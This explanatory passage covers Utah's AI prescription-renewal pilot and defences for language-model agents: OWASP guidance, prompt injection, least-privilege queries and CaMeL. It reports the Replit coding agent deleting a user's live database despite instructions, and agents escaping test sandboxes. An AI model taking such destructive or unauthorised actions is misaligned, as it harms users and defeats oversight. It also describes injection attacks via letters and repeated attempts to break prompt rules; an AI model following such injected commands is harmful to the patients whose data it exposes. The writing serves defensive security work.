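| Advice in the chat to take extra tablets | No | The guardian filter |

Even if a patient doesn't try to get round the prompt, the AI can ask every required question, apply the guidelines correctly and still renew a dangerous drug because an answer was untrue. The patient may have forgotten something, or may not know that dark stools can be a sign of bleeding. A human doctor can be misled too, but one who has the patient's notes and recent blood tests can check the answers against them.

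In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that pharmacy records are limited and may lack information such as laboratory results, blood pressure, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a reaction after a single dose. A prescription can also look active in the dispensing data after a doctor has stopped it.

Pavelle doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", drugs that lower cholesterol. He is probably right that few people would lie to obtain most of the listed medicines. But the second entry on the original list is a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Yet the state says on its web page that the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances". The Surescripts lookup should stop someone who has never been prescribed the remedy from obtaining it, but not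 a patient with an old prescription who exaggerates their headaches.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this step may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, later told the Associated Press that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

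The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that doctors were approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals, but complained that the board should have produced its letter in a public meeting.

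Doctors' review is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it hardly applies to the later ones, when the AI would send prescriptions before a doctor had seen them. The board's claim is also open to challenge. The state's memorandum of 6 May points out that busy practices often renew medicines with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

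The memorandum also concedes that these comparisons are imperfect, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's renewals are for long-term illness, where a full medical history helps most.

Even so, the office decided not to require access to patients' medical records. It noted an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and feared that a requirement would exclude people the pilot could help most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and document the reason if they decline.

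One of the office's arguments is weak. It reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, including any that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a listed blood-pressure drug, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

The office also proposed other changes:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.
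- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system should ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send any "yes" to a doctor.
- Patients on those three drugs should start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file.
- The AI should never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

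If the bleeding questions were a form with boxes to tick, software could guarantee the referral. If the chatbot asks them in its own words and interprets the replies, the referral depends on a rule in the prompt. Neither version would detect a false "no", but a required blood test would give the doctor evidence that doesn't depend on the patient's memory. The proposal doesn't mention ticagrelor, another drug on the original list that carries a risk of bleeding.

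The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the licensing board list clearer liability terms, better access to records and the removal of one drug among the pilot's improvements.

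### Results so far

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious.

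A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. This step could raise the agreement figure but not lower it, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic.

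More importantly, the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient hid a stomach ulcer, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. A high agreement rate suggests the AI applies the guidelines much as these doctors do, but it doesn't measure how often patients' histories are accurate.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate. This is reassuring, but a true rate of up to about 1.2 per cent could still produce no serious incidents even among 250 patients. The state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

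In August, seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in its first phase. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Pavelle hoped to add more drugs eventually. Michelle Mello of Stanford had already warned in a journal commentary that a vendor may change an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. It is unclear how many decisions doctors will check in the next phase. The agreement requires them to check every decision for 1,000 patients after the prescriptions go out, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10 per cent sample.

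The agreement's original 12-month term ended in late October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the program and dropped two drugs, but the article did not mention an extension.

Utah has approved a second renewal pilot, run by August AI. It will also check Surescripts and, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), screen patients for suicidal thoughts. August AI needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

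## Enforcing limits in code: OWASP's guidance and the CaMeL design

According to Doctronic, no chat message can get oxycodone past the drug list for Utah's prescription renewals, because the list is in ordinary software outside the model. OWASP, an open-source community that publishes guidance on software security, wants every limit on access to work this way. Its list of the ten main risks in products built on language models includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control.

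OWASP considers the leak of a system prompt a smaller problem than putting a password in the prompt or relying on the model to decide which users may see which records. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a prompt that mentions a $5,000 daily limit on transactions. Knowing that figure would help a thief little if the payment system itself refused any transfer above the limit.

Another example is a rule, much like line 8 of the invented clinic's prompt, that the model must give a fixed apology to anyone who asks about another user. OWASP points out that people can discover many such rules without seeing the prompt, by using the product and watching how it responds.

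Authorization means deciding who may see or do what. OWASP wants software to make these decisions in a "deterministic, auditable manner". A deterministic check gives the same answer whenever the same account makes the same request. An auditable check lets an inspector read the rule in advance and see in a log why the software refused a request. A model's decision can change with the wording of the request, and its explanation of a refusal is just more generated text.

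OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security vendor SecureFlag, explains that the entry has a new name and now covers everything the application gives the model but hides from the user, including retrieved documents and function descriptions. According to the guide, the main advice is still to keep secrets out of this text and enforce access elsewhere.

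The order of the list has changed more. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions or functions than its task needs, rose from sixth to third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection is still first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may be right, but the record would look much the same if few attackers had tried, so prompt injection's top ranking depends heavily on expert judgement.

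### Why prompt injection has no fix like the one for SQL injection

Programmers found a reliable fix for a similar weakness in databases, called SQL injection. An attacker types SQL, the language used to query many databases, into a form. A carelessly written application pastes that text into its own query, and the database runs it as a command. To prevent this, programmers use a parameterised query, which has a gap for the user's text. The application sends that text separately, and the database treats it only as a value, whatever it contains.

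In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, because next-token prediction doesn't separate instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, and providers can do so by training models to give that text less weight, but both methods impose a distinction that isn't built into the technology.

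He therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage.

David C advises developers to assess a product by assuming that anyone who can influence the model's input has direct access to all its tools, and then asking how bad the result could be. If the result would be unacceptable, the product may be a poor use for a language model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, while the clinic's assistant was reading a referral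 letter, it would have only the access that the clinic would give to the letter's sender.

The low attack success rates that providers reported in 2026 measure how often particular attackers succeeded. They don't refute this argument, because David C is asking whether anything rules out the next attempt. The rates still matter to a clinic whose assistant can do little harm, because the clinic may reasonably accept a small chance of a strange reply.

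### Line 8 as a sentence and as a query

Line 8 tells the clinic's assistant to look up and discuss only the appointments of the patient who has signed in. Suppose this sentence is the only safeguard. The assistant has a function that takes a patient number and returns that patient's appointments, and the database account behind it can read everyone's. When a patient asks about a Thursday appointment, the model fills in the patient number. If someone persuades it to fill in a neighbour's number, the database returns the neighbour's appointments, and only the model's training and the prompt can then keep the model from revealing them.

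In the second version, the function doesn't accept a patient number at all. The patient signs in with a password before the chat starts, and the application keeps the patient's number on its own server as part of the session. When the model asks for appointments, the application runs this query:

```
SELECT date, time, doctor
FROM appointments
WHERE patient_id = :session_patient_id
```

The last line restricts the result to one patient. The colon marks a placeholder in the parameterised query. The application fills in its value from the session, so neither the patient nor the model can set it.

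| | Sentence in the prompt | Query filtered by session |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the patient number | The model | The application |
| Records that can reach the model | Any patient's | The signed-in patient's |
| Likely reply to a question about a neighbour | A refusal, most of the time | A refusal or an invented answer |
| Effect of rewording the question | May change the result | None on the query |
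| How the clinic tests it | Many conversations, which give a failure rate | A few test accounts, which give a pass or a fail |

Because the neighbour's appointment never reaches the model, the most it can do is make one up, which might confuse somebody.

A programmer could easily build something in between that looks safe but isn't. If the query has the same last line but the model supplies the patient number, the database filters by whichever patient the model specifies. The code is then an ordinary confused deputy, which can be fixed.

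The filter also restricts only the data that passes through it. Another patient's details could still reach the model through a search of scanned letters, or through a memory feature that carries text from one conversation to the next. The clinic would have to limit each of these, and any function that changes records, to the patient signed in to the session. For instance, a request to cancel an appointment should fail unless the appointment belongs to that patient.

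### What a thousand attempts do to a 99.9 per cent rule

If the sentence in the prompt holds in 99.9 per cent of independent attempts to get round it, the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts, *n*:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A script could send a thousand messages in an afternoon unless the clinic limited the rate.

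Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. An attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be better. Once one wording works, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and the second success takes almost no effort. But attempts on the same rule also face the same model, so if fifty have failed, the model may follow that rule very reliably.

The bounty test that Guo and colleagues ran on OpenAI's trained model shows the second effect. Participants made an average of 52 attempts per task. If each attempt had an independent 0.4 per cent chance of success, they would have broken the rule in about 19 per cent of tasks, but they broke it in only 11.7 per cent. Their successes were probably concentrated on a few weak rules.

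Attackers need to practise, and David C sees this as a chance to detect them. If the clinic logs the model's requests as well as its replies, a burst of failed function calls from one account may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

The formula doesn't apply to the database filter. If the query is correct, every attempt fails, no matter how many are made. If a programmer has left out the last line, any patient who tries will get through. That would be a worse failure than an occasional lapse, but a simple test with two accounts should expose it before launch.

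### Least privilege in practice

The filter is one application of least privilege, and the clinic can apply the same principle to each thing the assistant does.

| Task | Access to grant | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Show appointments | The signed-in patient's future appointments | Medical notes and other patients' records |
| Book | Free slots, without the names in the occupied ones | Changes to doctors' timetables |
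| Cancel | The signed-in patient's appointments, with a button to confirm | Cancelling in bulk |
| Send a confirmation | The address on the patient's file | Any address that appears in the chat |

The last row matters because an assistant that can write to any address gives an attacker a way to send data out, even if every other permission is reasonable. For products whose tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends several agents, each with only the permissions for its own work.

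An accident at Replit, a programming platform, shows what can happen when an agent has more access than it needs. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using it to build an application. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The instruction came from him as a user, not from a system prompt written by Replit. Nobody was attacking the agent or asking it to disobey, but its access allowed the deletion. Replit's chief executive afterwards announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. An agent confined to a development copy could not have deleted Lemkin's live data, even if it ignored his instructions.

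### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The clinic's filter is simple because the assistant needs only one patient's appointments. An agent that reads letters, emails or web pages and then acts on them is harder to secure, because the material it must read may contain an attack.

Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea into CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL's parts fit together.

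Suppose a receptionist at the clinic types, "Send Mr Okafor's appointment time to the doctor who referred him." The doctor's email address is in a referral letter from outside the clinic.

1. A planning model receives the receptionist's request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the letter, find the doctor's address in it, look up the appointment, send the email.
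2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the letter and labels it with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A second model reads the letter and returns an email address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the address under a label recording that it came from the letter. Any value that the program later computes from the address inherits the label.
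5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the requested action, its arguments and their labels. The function allows the action or refuses it, and gives a reason.

Suppose someone has hidden a command in the letter to send the clinic's whole patient list to a stranger. The planning model never reads the letter. Even if the reading model follows the command, it can only return a false value where the program expects an address. The program has no step that fetches the patient list, and nothing in the letter can add one. The trusted request fixes which actions can happen and under what conditions, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

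The attacker can still try to change the address so that Mr Okafor's appointment time goes to the wrong person. The labels and the policy are meant to stop this. For example, the clinic might allow appointment details to go only to addresses in its own directory of doctors. The interpreter would then refuse the attacker's address, but it would also refuse the correct address of a doctor who had just moved to a new practice.

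### Results and costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking and similar tasks, some of which include planted injections. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness.

Later tests by other groups confirm CaMeL's security but find a larger loss in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran both systems on the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and SecureClaw completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed 31 per cent of tasks and SecureClaw 57 per cent. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in the comparison, and an adapted version may perform worse than the original, so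 29 of 97 is not a definitive score for CaMeL.

Zero successful attacks in 629 attempts would by itself be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5 per cent. The design gives a better reason for confidence, because injected commands cannot reach the planning model. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a defence for small models, also tested a standard, purely textual defence that repeats the user's request to keep the model on its task. Attackers still succeeded in 969 of 7,432 cases, or 13 per cent.

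Two features of CaMeL's design account for many of the tasks it fails to complete. The planning model writes its program without seeing the data, so it can't handle a request such as "do what the email asks", where the data determines the steps. The policies also block some legitimate actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. CaMeL was also much slower than simple prompts and filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), another defence.

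The planning problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for every situation it could predict, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. The adapted agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance that leading models achieve without the defence.

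These losses may shrink. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lost less under a stricter version of CaMeL, probably because they write better plans. Other researchers think the added security is worth the loss. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) welcomed a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who propose designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. A clinic that only wants to move appointments loses very little under such a design.

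### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

CaMeL fixes the set of possible actions, but false information can still influence which of them happens. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, a deceptive element on a web page caused the reading model to return false information, and the interpreter then followed a branch that the planner had written for a different situation. At the clinic, a plan might book urgent referrals this week and routine ones next month. If a letter caused the reading model to classify an urgent referral as routine, the patient would wait until next month even though every step in the plan was authorised.

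Foerster and colleagues tried checking the reading model's answers against the page's underlying code and against another model, but they could get around these checks too. A policy helps little here, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning that code could check.

CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues explain that it labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. A later step can then act on the unchanged variable and reveal the secret. Only the planning model writes programs, so an attacker couldn't write such a program directly. The flaw therefore probably weakens CaMeL's guarantee without making attacks easy.

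Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL and used proof-checking software to prove that its tracking is correct. On the banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off.

CaMeL has another gap when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent its own CaMeL protection and found that text one agent had handled as untrusted data could become part of the next agent's instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had it, and none when the agents also kept instructions and data in separate channels. Protecting each agent separately therefore didn't preserve the guarantee that is CaMeL's main attraction.

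Policies like CaMeL's are also better at forbidding actions than at requiring them. The interpreter runs a policy when the program calls a tool, so it has no natural way to detect a missing call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. An escalation rule at a clinic also requires an action, since the danger is that nobody alerts the nurse.

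Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It maps the program's possible states and tests whether the required step occurs on every path. If a path lacks the step, CaMeLoT sends that path back to the planning model, which can repair the program. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs. It can confirm that the program sends the alert after detecting an emergency, but the detection still depends on a model.

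### Layers of control in a health system

Hospitals have to combine these methods with their own staff and records. Goh, Liu and colleagues review the risks for health systems in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a Viewpoint (opinion article) published on 8 October 2026. They propose a framework but acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it in real hospitals.

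Goh and colleagues separate the risks that arise before a model enters clinical use from those that arise afterwards. Before deployment, someone may corrupt the model itself. In one study they cite, false medical claims making up 0.001 per cent of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful advice. In another, hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. A hospital's system prompt is unlikely to correct such a model, and permissions limit what the model can access but not what it tells a patient. They therefore want developers to document where the model and its data came from, and the hospital's security team to verify this.

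After deployment, they propose four layers.

| Layer | What happens there | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Software confirms the user's identity and limits the number of requests | Hospital IT security |
| Input | Software screens messages and documents for known attacks | Developers |
| Output | Software checks each requested action against a list of permitted ones, and filters replies | Developers, with clinical governance for permissions |
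| Human approval | A clinician approves or rejects important actions, such as changing a record | Clinicians |

For example, an assistant could draft discharge instructions and prepare changes to a patient's medicines, but the medication list would stay the same until a clinician approved the changes.

The layers are meant to keep one layer's failure from compromising the whole system, but they are not equally strong. Screening for known attacks is close to the method David C distrusts most, because an attacker can reword a command endlessly. The check on requested actions doesn't depend on wording, so it should still work when the screening fails. Human approval can catch errors that the other two layers miss, provided the clinician has time to read the draft and can consult information the model hasn't gathered.

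The division of responsibility may be the most useful part for a small clinic. Goh and colleagues want clinical governance committees to define what the assistant may do, developers to build the controls, and security staff to configure them. A programmer alone would probably not know that a referral is more serious than a booking.

### The limits of infrastructure-level controls

Code can't make the clinic's assistant friendly, as line 1 requires, or reliably enforce line 4. A database filter can keep medicine records away from the model, but the model could still suggest an ibuprofen dose based on its training. The clinic could replace all free text with buttons, which would solve the problem but remove most of the reason for using a language model.

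OWASP recommends that an independent system inspect the model's replies. Judging whether a sentence amounts to medical advice usually requires another model, which an attacker may also be able to mislead. Garby and colleagues make the same objection to classifiers that look for injections, calling them an arms race that "guarantees nothing". A second model can still lower the failure rate, as Guo and colleagues' filter did. Even a fixed message outside the chat depends on something to trigger it, and ChatGPT Health's crisis banner proved unreliable.

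Permissions can also be wrong. Someone may grant broad access for a test and forget to remove it, or connect a new function to an old account that can read everything. Incidents in 2026 showed that even test environments designed to isolate AI agents can have faults that let the agents out. The clinic therefore needs to retest its controls whenever it adds a function.

A permission check can work correctly and still block legitimate requests. The filter on line 8 blocks a mother who wants to move her son's appointment and a man who manages his father's care. A model working only from a prompt might help them after a sensible conversation, but it might also help an estranged husband who tells a similar story. To help the mother safely, the clinic has to record who may act for whom, write a query that checks that record, and have someone update it when a child turns 18 or a court order changes.
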